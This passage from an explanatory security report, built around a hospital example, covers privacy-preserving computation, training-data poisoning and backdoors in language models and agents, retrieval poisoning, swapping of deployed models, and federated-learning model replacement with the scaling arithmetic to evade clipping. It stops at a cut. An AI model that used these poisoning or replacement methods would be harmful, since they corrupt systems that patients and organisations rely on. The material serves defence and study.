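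Hospital A picks a random number, 57, and sends it to server 1. It sends server 2 the number that brings the total to 12, which is 55, because 57 + 55 = 112 and the last two digits are 12. Hospital B sends 81 to server 1 and 49 to server 2, because 81 + 49 = 130. Each server adds what it received:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 57 | 55 | 12 |
| Hospital B | 81 | 49 | 30 |
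| Total | 38 | 04 | 42 |

The servers publish only their totals, which add up to 42. The number each server receives from hospital A looks random and, on its own, fits every possible count equally well. If the two operators compare what they received, they can recover both counts.

Each server can also multiply its numbers by a publicly known number on its own. But the servers must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers or to check whether a hidden number is above zero. A neural network requires a huge number of both operations, so the servers spend much of their time communicating.

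Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The hospital encrypts its data with a scheme that lets the server add and multiply encrypted values without ever having the decryption key. If the server uses the scheme's version of addition to combine the encrypted forms of 12 and 30, the result decrypts to 42. Each encrypted value contains a little random error, which grows with every operation, especially multiplication. The server has to run a slow refreshing step before the error spoils the result. It must also replace operations such as comparisons with approximations built from additions and multiplications.

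Chrapek and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption can make a computation up to 10,000 times slower, so an answer that normally takes one second could take nearly three hours. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) took about ten minutes on one GPU to process a short text with BERT-base, a language model with only 110 million weights. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which uses multi-party computation, took about five minutes to generate a single token with LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to be usable for conversation.

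Simpler tasks are much more practical. Adding up counts from several hospitals, for example, takes almost no computing. The NSA recommends multi-party computation when organisations train a model together without pooling their data, but warns that privacy techniques can require too much computing to be practical.

### Whom the user still has to trust

| Method | Who can no longer read the data | Whom the user must still trust |
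|---|---|---|
| Storage encryption | Someone who steals a disk or copies the encrypted files | Everyone with permission to decrypt, the key management service and the operators of the machines that process the data |
| Encryption in transit | Someone who taps the network | The operators of the computers at both ends, and of any machine that decrypts the traffic on the way |
| Trusted execution environment | The machine's operator, unless an attack like those above succeeds | The chip maker, the authors of the approved code and everyone with physical access to the server |
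| Multi-party computation | Any single server operator | Enough of the operators not to share what they received |
| Homomorphic encryption | The server's operator | Whoever holds the decryption key, and the operator to run the right computation |

Homomorphic encryption requires the least trust to keep data secret, but it doesn't by itself stop the server from running a different computation and returning a wrong answer. Many of the faster forms of multi-party computation also assume that every server follows the agreed steps. A trusted execution environment offers some protection against both spying and tampering with a small fraction of the computing overhead, but a hospital that uses one has to trust everyone with physical access to the server.

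None of these methods limits what a finished model reveals about its training data, a risk that differential privacy is designed to reduce. For a hospital that trains on its own premises, tightly restricting the use of decryption keys will usually protect data better than a trusted execution environment, because the most likely thief has a stolen login. A trusted execution environment is more useful when the hospital rents computers, particularly from a large provider with well-guarded buildings. If the hospital has reason to suspect the provider, it should keep the scans on its own machines.

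## Tampering with training and deployment data

Encryption hides the hospital's scans from a thief, but it doesn't show whether their labels are correct. An outsider can poison training data before a developer collects it by altering a web page the developer will download. Someone with access to the developer's storage can alter the data between collection and training. Once the model is in use, an attacker can also tamper with documents it looks up or feedback it later learns from.

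Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, while other poisoning plants a backdoor, which stays hidden until the input contains a trigger. Suppose an attacker adds 100 scans to the hospital's training data, each showing a tumour and a small white square in one corner, and labels them all "clear". The model reduces its error on these scans by learning to associate the square with "clear". Ordinary scans don't contain the square, so training on them doesn't correct the association. The model still diagnoses ordinary scans normally, so the hospital's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

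### Buying expired web addresses

Publishers of very large image datasets often release only each image's web address and caption. Each developer then downloads the images, sometimes years after the publisher collected them. If a website's domain name expires in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different content.

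At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 captioned images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

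The researchers then tested the attack's effect using their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made a newly trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60 per cent of attempts. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

The $60 price applies to the datasets as they were in 2023. After the team contacted the publishers, those of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests the team had logged. If a developer turns on the check, the program discards any image that has changed since the publisher computed its hash. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

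The check also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. A check that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could craft a poisoned image to pass it.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

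Developers who train on Wikipedia usually download a snapshot, a full copy of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on a page when it was copied. An attacker who knows when a page will be copied can edit it shortly beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

The program copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an article copied three hours into one snapshot would be copied about three hours into the next. The team could therefore predict most copying times to within about 30 minutes. They used records of how quickly volunteers had reversed past edits to estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for other languages was 8.2 per cent, and the highest was 25.3 per cent. The team made no edits themselves.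 They did not account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit, so a real attacker would probably have reached fewer articles.

Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism takes 2.5 hours to detect on average, so a random order would protect about 90 per cent of articles from an edit made at a random time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either fix.

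### Posting comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia is a small part of the text that language models learn from. Most of that text comes from crawls, in which a program copies pages from across the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages instead of posting on live sites.

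Of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. When researchers inserted comments and converted the pages to plain text, 71.9 per cent of the comments survived, and 5.5 per cent of those passed developers' filters for low-quality pages. Together, these rates imply that an attacker could get a comment into the training data through about 0.13 per cent of pages. To poison 250 pages of training data, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000, of which about 6,500 would have a comment section. The attacker could automate the posting, although some sites block this. Companies' own crawls and filters may also differ from the public ones in the test.

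### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model size they tested (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, an attacker would need more poisoned documents for larger models, because they are trained on more text.

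They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. For each size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training. At this ratio, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes at half and twice this ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

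The team considered an attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

The likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution. They saw a similar pattern when they made an existing model switch from English to German, which suggests the result isn't limited to gibberish.

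The study doesn't show that 250 documents can implant any behaviour in any model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, which the team chose because they could measure it without further training. The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights, and companies' leading models are probably much larger. The study also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a model that continues text into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

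### Do backdoors survive later training?

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up, though not a replication. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The researchers gave the agent each test request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

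The largest agent issued the command for 92.7 per cent of requests when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and for 10.5 per cent when it was a string of rare symbols. A file path like this could appear naturally on a target company's computers, so the attacker would not have to insert it. Agents almost never issued the command without a trigger. Before post-training, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5 and 58.3 per cent respectively at the largest size).

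The wording of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. The successful documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, like that of a software manual. When the team used imitation conversations instead, the figure fell from 92.7 per cent to 3.2 per cent. This makes the attack harder to stop, because ordinary prose is harder to filter out than text that looks like a chat transcript.

Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 poisoned documents with the rare-symbol trigger, and the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of requests in a single training run. These documents were shorter than those in the 250-document study, so the total amount of poisoned text was similar (about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000). Running a command after post-training is a harder behaviour to implant than producing gibberish, so the low success rate does not contradict Souly and colleagues. All the models trained on the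 same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters.

Post-training on clean data can remove most of the effect of other kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent poison, a model with 1.3 billion weights chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After post-training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect, whereas the backdoors of Hu and colleagues grew stronger with model size. This may be because later training easily changes a general preference but seldom affects a response to a trigger that is absent from the training data. These experiments didn't test that explanation directly, so developers can't rely on post-training to clean a model.

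### Changing data between collection and training

An attacker with access to stored data can choose exactly which examples to change. Anyone who found one of the exposed Hugging Face keys with write permission could have altered datasets this way. A dishonest radiologist or labelling contractor could do the same through the annotation tool.

Post-training examples are an attractive target because they are few and directly teach behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a backdoor attack on the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Altering 2 per cent of them made the attack succeed on more than 90 per cent of requests containing the attacker's trigger, while the model still refused nearly all harmful requests without it. Later clean training that taught the model to prefer harmless answers deactivated the backdoor.

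The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share here too. When Souly and colleagues adapted a Meta model with 8 billion weights, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed. A hospital therefore can't protect a set of corrections from a dishonest contributor just by collecting more corrections from honest ones.

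### Poisoning what a deployed system looks up

Many systems search a database before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A hospital's AI assistant might look up treatment guidelines when a nurse asks about a dose. The system represents the question and each stored text as a list of numbers, picks the few texts whose lists are most similar to the question's, and gives those texts to the language model along with the question.

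To change the answer, an attacker needs a text that is similar enough to the question for the system to retrieve it and that leads the model to the false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) inserted five such texts for each target question into a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the questions, compared with less than 70 per cent for five earlier attacks. A large database provides little protection, because the model receives only the few texts that the search returns.

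*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one poisoned text per question and still reports better results than existing attacks. Retrieving several texts in the hope that the accurate ones will outweigh the false one is therefore a weak defence. The attack targets particular questions, so it suits an attacker who can guess what staff will ask, such as what the recommended dose of a common drug is.

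*PoisonedRAG* also tested several defences, including rewording the question and rejecting text with unusually high perplexity, but found them insufficient. A reworded question is still about the same dose, so the search can still find the false text. A false dose in a well-written paragraph may be no harder to predict than a true one. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activity as it answers. This could catch well-written false text, but it requires access to that activity, which customers of a remote service usually don't have.

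The hospital can do more by controlling who adds documents. If a pharmacist must approve and sign each guideline, and the assistant searches only signed guidelines, an intruder without the signing key can't add a false one. This doesn't work for an assistant that searches the open web, where anyone can publish a page.

Attackers can also poison data that the system later learns from. If the hospital retrains its X-ray model on clinicians' corrections, someone with a clinician's login could repeatedly submit false corrections for scans that contain a trigger.

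### Source checks, signed manifests and provenance records

A dataset manifest lists every file with its hash, source and collection date, and the person responsible for the dataset signs the list. Changing a file makes its hash differ from the one in the manifest, and changing the manifest makes the signature invalid. The labels need hashes too. For a very large dataset, a Merkle tree lets users check one file without the whole list.

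The manifest protects data only against changes made after signing. If an attacker replaces an image on a website on Monday and the hospital downloads and signs it on Tuesday, every later signature check will succeed because the image has not changed since Tuesday. A hash that the dataset's publisher computed before Monday would reveal the replacement. But if the attacker poisoned the image before the publisher collected it, the publisher's hash will match the poisoned version.

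Source checks can help with this earlier period. A developer can use data only from publishers it trusts, or accept a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing crawls to find newly added text. These checks discard useful data, and an attacker who can post thousands of comments can fake agreement.

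An append-only log of data changes can also record where each item came from. If the developer finds one poisoned document, the record helps them find others from the same website, contributor or date. This works well against an attacker who bought one expired domain, but less well against poisoned comments scattered over thousands of unrelated sites.

### Why sampling and filtering miss rare poison

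Inspecting a random sample is a good way to estimate how much of a dataset is mislabelled, but a poor way to find a few poisoned documents. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and a team reads 10,000 of them. The chance of meeting at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the team would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At one minute each, that is 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. A reader would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which might look like an ordinary software manual.

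Software can check every document, but it has to catch nearly all the poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) compared four filters on 19 poisoned collections of captioned images. The last column below applies each filter's average result to 250 poisoned examples:

| Filter | Average share of poison caught | Poisoned examples left out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 4 |
| VDC | 46.9% | 133 |
| CLIPScore Filtering | 36.5% | 159 |
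| Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples | 7.4% | 232 |

An attacker who needed 250 examples to get past TraceGuard would have to plant about 15,600. But TraceGuard also wrongly removed 5.4 per cent of the clean data on average. In a dataset of 100 million, that would mean discarding 5.4 million clean examples to remove 246 planted ones. Developers may accept this loss if the discarded examples are typical of the rest, but not if they are mostly cases of rare diseases.

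These results come from TraceGuard's own developers and cover images with captions, so they may not apply to plain text. Attackers can also design poison to avoid filters. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes poisoned images and captions that data filters could not distinguish from clean ones even at strict settings. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026), the triggers are common words that fit the attacker's chosen output. A filter based on similarity scores could not separate poisoned examples from clean ones because their scores largely overlapped.

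### Removing poison after it gets in

If the hospital finds a false guideline in its assistant's database, it can delete the guideline, and later answers will no longer draw on it. But deleting a poisoned scan from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. The reliable remedy is to retrain from scratch without the suspect data, because a model built on the poisoned one may inherit the backdoor. This may be cheap for a small X-ray classifier, but for a large language model it means repeating a very expensive training run.

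Retraining works only if the developer removes enough of the poisoned data. If an attacker planted 600 documents and the developer finds half of them, the remaining 300 would still be more than the number that backdoored every model in the 250-document study. A developer who can identify the poisoned source should therefore remove everything from it, including documents that look harmless.

Continuing to train the existing model on clean data costs less, but it had mixed results in the experiments described above. It weakened the backdoor that made a model switch to German, and clean preference training deactivated the one in the refusal examples, but the agents' backdoors survived three stages of clean post-training. Developers who choose this option therefore need to test the finished model for backdoors, which is difficult if they don't know the trigger.

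### How well the May 2025 guidance holds up

The guidance that the NSA and its partner agencies published in May 2025 gives sound advice on protecting data after collection. It recommends that organisations sign a dataset when they take it in, check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails. This would expose an intruder who changed stored labels without a valid signing key, but not a radiologist who signed a false label.

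The agencies recognise that signing data doesn't fix data that was already bad. They ask organisations to check data for malicious material before signing it, and they advise those without the resources to do so against using web-crawled datasets for now. But they call filtering such data a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. The guidance therefore offers no dependable solution for data that was poisoned before it was collected.

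The NSA wants suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This proposal has a similar weakness, because a supplier could honestly sign the certificate while 250 undiscovered compromised documents remained in the data. A certificate is more informative if it comes with test results for the supplier's filters, which the agencies also recommend where possible.

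Later research has weakened the advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. The NSA gives this advice only for cases with few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that in such cases more than 20 times as much clean text made no difference. Adding clean data may still help against general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's errors on clean text rise with the poisoned share of its training data, approximately following a power law. They didn't measure backdoors, so their result is compatible with Souly and colleagues' 250-document study.

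The guidance also suggests that slow changes in a model's performance usually come from natural changes in its input, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. This can help detect crude sabotage. However, a backdoored model may show no change until someone uses the trigger, and an attacker can poison clinicians' corrections a few at a time. A hospital should not take steady accuracy on ordinary scans as evidence that its training data is clean.

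## How a deployed model is replaced

Data poisoning changes a model through its training, but an attacker can also replace an X-ray model after a hospital has tested and approved it. The approval covers one particular file. Before using the model on patients, the hospital copies that file from the training machine to storage, then to the model registry, a server, and perhaps portable X-ray machines. An attacker can substitute an altered version during any of these transfers.

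RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials, and tampered build or packaging steps as ways an attacker could replace a deployed model. RAND rates these attacks as moderately difficult, and thinks they have become easier because developers now take many models from public collections that keep weak records of their origins.

### From the training machine to the registry

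A training run saves the model's weights to a file in a storage area. The model's registry entry may hold only a name, a version number and the file's location. Someone who can write to the storage area can then overwrite the file without changing the registry entry.

*Becoming the trainer* (Hawkins) describes how IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their own systems, replaced a model in SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service. The team needed credentials with write access to stored files but only read access to the model registry. It could then look up a registered model, download its file and replace it with an altered copy. A hospital that restricted write access to its registry, but not to the storage behind it, would be open to the same attack.

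The model was saved in a file format that can run commands when a program loads it. The team added a command that gave them control of the machine running the model, so they didn't need to change the model's answers. An attacker with the same access could have changed the weights instead.

Many organisations also run a build step, in which a program converts the weights to a smaller or faster format. Conversion changes the file's hash even if nobody has tampered with it, so comparing the hashes before and after does not expose a malicious conversion program. The hospital can test and approve the converted file instead of the original. If the conversion always gives the same result for the same input, the hospital can also repeat it on a separate machine and compare the outputs.

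X-Force Red has shown how an attacker could get into the machines that train models. Using a stolen access token for a client's source code, the team altered a project file. The training system then fetched and ran the new code, which gave the team access to the training machine. According to Hawkins, such machines often hold credentials for other systems, including the server that keeps track of models.

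### From the registry to servers and devices

A registry usually keeps several versions of a model, and a label such as "production" marks the one that servers should load. Suppose version 7 of the X-ray model is current, and the hospital withdrew version 6 because it missed small tumours. Anyone with permission to move labels can put "production" back on version 6. The model files stay the same, and version 6 still has its valid signature from when the hospital approved it. To guard against this, the hospital needs a protected record of which version is current, or a rule that a second person must approve every label change.

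Each server keeps its own copy of the file and loads it into memory when the model starts. A server administrator, or a thief with the administrator's password, can overwrite that copy while the registry still holds the correct one. If the hospital spreads its scans evenly over four servers and the attacker alters the copy on one of them, about a quarter of the scans go through the altered model. A single test scan has a three in four chance of reaching an unaltered server.

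Some models run on the user's own device. A portable X-ray machine with the model on board works without a network connection, but malicious software or anyone with administrator rights on the machine can change the model file. The attacker has to repeat this on every machine, so taking over the update system is far more efficient, because the machines then download the altered model themselves. The altered Claude Code extension spread in a similar way through Cursor's marketplace.

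### Taking over an abandoned publisher's name

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need access to any of the hospital's systems. Developers often fetch models from Hugging Face by name, in the form publisher/model. Saraf and Balassiano, security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the name again. The new owner can then upload a model under the old model's name, and programs that still use that name will download it.

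If the publisher deletes its account, downloads fail until someone else takes the name, so a user has a chance to notice. A transfer of ownership is more dangerous. Suppose a larger company buys the publisher of a lung model and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so users' software keeps working. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, requests go to the attacker's model instead of being redirected, and users see no interruption.

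Unit 42 looked for models with deleted publishers on other platforms that offer models from Hugging Face:

| Platform | Finding | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Several such models still on offer and marked as verified; one takeover demonstrated | Daily scans that block deployment of models whose publisher has gone |
| Microsoft Azure AI Foundry | Several such models still on offer; one takeover demonstrated | None described |
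| Kaggle, owned by Google | Several such models on offer | None described |
| Open-source projects on GitHub | Thousands of code repositories that refer to names open to takeover | None described |

In both takeovers, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing a hidden command, and deployed it through the cloud platform. On Vertex AI, this gave them access to an isolated environment with limited reach. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the service running the model, which an attacker could have used to start breaking into a customer's wider systems. They removed the malicious code afterwards.

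Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025 and also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face. When Unit 42 published its findings that September, it said the risk still existed. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* mentions only Google's change. It is unclear whether Microsoft or Hugging Face has since fixed the problem.

The attack works only if the publisher has deleted its account. According to a reply in *Claiming inactive username*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, the company does not remove inactive accounts or give their names to other people. A publisher therefore keeps its name even if it stops updating its models.

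Other services have stricter rules about reusing names. When a user renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the old names of any public container images (ready-to-run software packages) with more than 5,000 downloads. A similar rule would protect popular models, but a specialised hospital model might never reach the threshold.

Users can protect themselves by specifying a model's exact version as well as its name. Hugging Face identifies each version by a value computed from its contents, so an attacker who takes over the name can't supply different files under the old identifier. Unit 42 also recommends keeping a checked copy of the model in the organisation's own storage, and searching code for model names in unexpected places such as default settings and comments.

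### Demonstrations and real attacks

X-Force Red overwrote model files and altered training code in simulated attacks its clients had ordered. Unit 42 carried out its takeovers on real commercial platforms, but deployed the malicious models itself. The attacks that move a label, overwrite a copy on a server or change a file on a device are inferred from how these systems work, so the evidence for them is weaker than for attacks that someone has carried out and described.

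In May 2026, attackers published a fake version of an OpenAI "privacy filter" model on Hugging Face under a lookalike name. *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić) reports that the fake model installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although someone may have inflated that number. The attackers impersonated OpenAI's model without changing OpenAI's own files.

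Many organisations download models from Hugging Face, so the July 2026 intrusion could have led to many deployed models being replaced. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings don't rule out that the intruder had write access.

The attack on Cursor's marketplace is the clearest real replacement among these cases, but it replaced a program rather than a model. None of the cases is a confirmed swap of an organisation's approved weights. Such swaps may be rare, or victims may not have noticed or disclosed them.

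### Replacing a model from inside its training

Suppose 100 hospitals want to train an X-ray model together without sharing their scans. In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to some of the hospitals. Each one trains it on its own scans and returns an update, which is the set of changes to the model's weights. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts another round. The scans never leave the hospitals, but the server can't check how a hospital produced its update.

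A dishonest participant can exploit this to replace the shared model. Researchers in this field use the term "model replacement" for an update designed so that the server's own averaging produces the attacker's model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced the attack. Let G(t) be the shared model in round t, and Lᵢ the model that participant i has trained from it. The server computes

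G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ(Lᵢ − G(t)),

where n is the total number of participants, the sum covers those that the server selected for the round, and η controls how far each round moves the model.

The attacker wants the shared model to become X, a model that works normally but contains a backdoor. Submitting X itself would achieve little, because the server divides the change by n. Late in training, however, the honest updates point in different directions and almost cancel. The attacker can treat their sum as zero and solve the equation for the model to submit:

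(n/η)(X − G(t)) + G(t).

If n = 100 and η = 1, an attacker who wants to move a shared weight from G = 0.50 to X = 0.53 can't just submit 0.53, because that would move the weight by only 0.03/100, to 0.5003. The attacker submits 100 × 0.03 + 0.50 = 3.50 instead. The server subtracts the current value of 0.50 and divides the resulting update of 3.00 by 100. The shared weight rises by 0.03 to exactly 0.53 if the other updates cancel out. If they add up to 0.20, it becomes 0.532, which is still close to the attacker's target.

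Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 100 simulated participants, 10 of them selected in each round. They wanted the model to label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds. One malicious submission in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without affecting the model's ordinary accuracy. The rate then fell gradually as honest participants continued training.

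An attacker who had repeated chances and controlled 1 per cent of participants did as well as one who controlled 20 per cent but only poisoned their training data. In a second experiment, on a model that predicts the next word a person will type, backdoors planted near the end of training tended to last, but those planted early soon disappeared because the model was still learning common patterns and large updates from honest participants overwrote them.

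*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practice than sending backdoored updates over many rounds, which requires no special control over the training process. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker didn't control the server either, but participants can't choose when the server selects them. This limitation matters less if participants keep training the model after its release, because the attacker has many more chances to be selected.

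### Limiting the size of updates

A submission of 3.50 stands out when everyone else's is near 0.50. The server can respond with norm clipping, which shrinks any update whose size is above a fixed limit S. An update's size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its weights. To shrink an update, the server multiplies all of it by S divided by its size.

If the model has one weight and the limit is 0.1, clipping shrinks the attacker's update from 3.00 to 0.1. The shared weight then moves by 0.1/100 = 0.001, to 0.501 instead of 0.53. The attacker would need 30 such updates to move the weight by 0.03, if honest participants did not undo the change. Those updates could come from 30 participants in one round or from one participant selected 30 times.

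An attacker can also reduce the size of the update that a backdoor needs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the malicious model with a penalty for anything the server's checks would flag as abnormal, such as a large distance from the shared model. Choosing a backdoor phrase with a rare opening and a common ending also helped, because the attacker then had less existing behaviour to overcome. Making the word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "palatable" required an update of size 89.5, while completing "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious" required one of size 26.7.

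A tighter limit would stop more of these attacks, but it would also shrink honest updates, such as a large one from a hospital with unusual patients, which may have good reason to send it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping combined with random noise in rounds of 1,000 participants. The attack still worked for some backdoors if the attacker controlled 50 participants. Limits and noise strong enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

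### When the server cannot see individual updates

An update can reveal something about the data used to compute it, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the updates. This protects patients' data, but it also hides an attacker's update. If ten hospitals' updates to one weight add up to 3.00, the server can't determine whether one hospital sent 3.00 and the others sent 0, or all ten sent 0.30. Even if the total looks suspicious, the server can't identify which update to reject.

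Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't clip them. It can ask participants to clip their own updates, but an attacker will skip this step. A stronger protocol would make each participant prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. At the time, Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered it a difficult open problem to add such checks to secure aggregation while keeping it secure and efficient.

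The right choice depends partly on who takes part. A hundred hospitals under contract with one another could accept some risk to privacy and let a trusted server inspect their updates. Millions of anonymous phone users have more reason to want their updates hidden, and the organiser knows much less about who they are.

### What recent tests of clipping found

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, tested many attacks and defences under the same conditions, because earlier studies had used such different settings that their results were hard to compare. In the image test, the attacker controlled 10 of 100 participants. The server could see every update, so the results don't apply to systems with secure aggregation. The table gives the share of images containing the trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted:

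| Attack | Plain averaging | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Model replacement in a single round | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Repeated updates, fixed trigger | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Repeated updates, trigger optimised by the A3FL method | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Repeated updates, trigger optimised by the IBA method | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Clipping stopped the single-round attack, which depends on one huge update, but barely slowed an attacker who sent ordinary-sized updates for up to 300 rounds. On a second dataset of handwritten characters, the fixed trigger succeeded slightly more often with clipping (66.9 per cent) than without it (65.2 per cent).

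Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could fool the image model up to 60 per cent of the time before any poisoning began, so the figures for these triggers only partly reflect a change to the model. The assumption that an attacker controls 10 per cent of participants is also generous to the attacker, since it would mean 10 dishonest hospitals out of 100, or 100,000 compromised phones out of a million. All the models had fewer than 20 million weights, so large language models may behave differently.

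Replacing clipping with another defence can let the single-round attack succeed again. Krum, a method that selects the update closest to its neighbours instead of averaging them all, reduced the success rate of the repeated fixed-trigger attack to 5.1 per cent. But the single-round attack still succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time, because the malicious updates were close to one another and Krum tended to select them. A server that checks only an update's size or its similarity to others can therefore still accept a malicious one.

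Researchers still treat clipping as a partial defence. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) proposes testing it with a method that gives each participant a partly personal model, as an alternative to Krum that needs less computation. *BackDFL* (2026) includes scaled model replacement among six attacks on decentralised federated learning, in which participants exchange models directly. There is no central server to enforce a single clipping limit, so each participant must decide which of its neighbours' updates to accept.

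## What an altered model does and whether tests find it

An attacker who can replace a hospital's X-ray model has to decide what to change. The model file holds the weights and often a computation graph, which is the list of operations that turns an input into an answer. The file may also contain code that runs when a program loads it. When the model starts, the machine copies the weights into memory, where an attacker may be able to change them without touching the file.

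| Place of the change | What the attacker needs | What the change leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Permission to write or publish the file, in a format that can hold commands | Commands in the file, and unexpected programs or connections on the machine that loads it |
| Weights | A copy of the weights to edit, and permission to write or publish the result | Different numbers in the file, but no new code |
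| Computation graph | A copy of the exported model, and permission to write or publish the result | Extra operations in the graph, possibly with the original weights unchanged |
| Weights in memory | Permission to run programs on the same GPU as the model | Different numbers in memory, while the file stays correct |

### Commands in a model file

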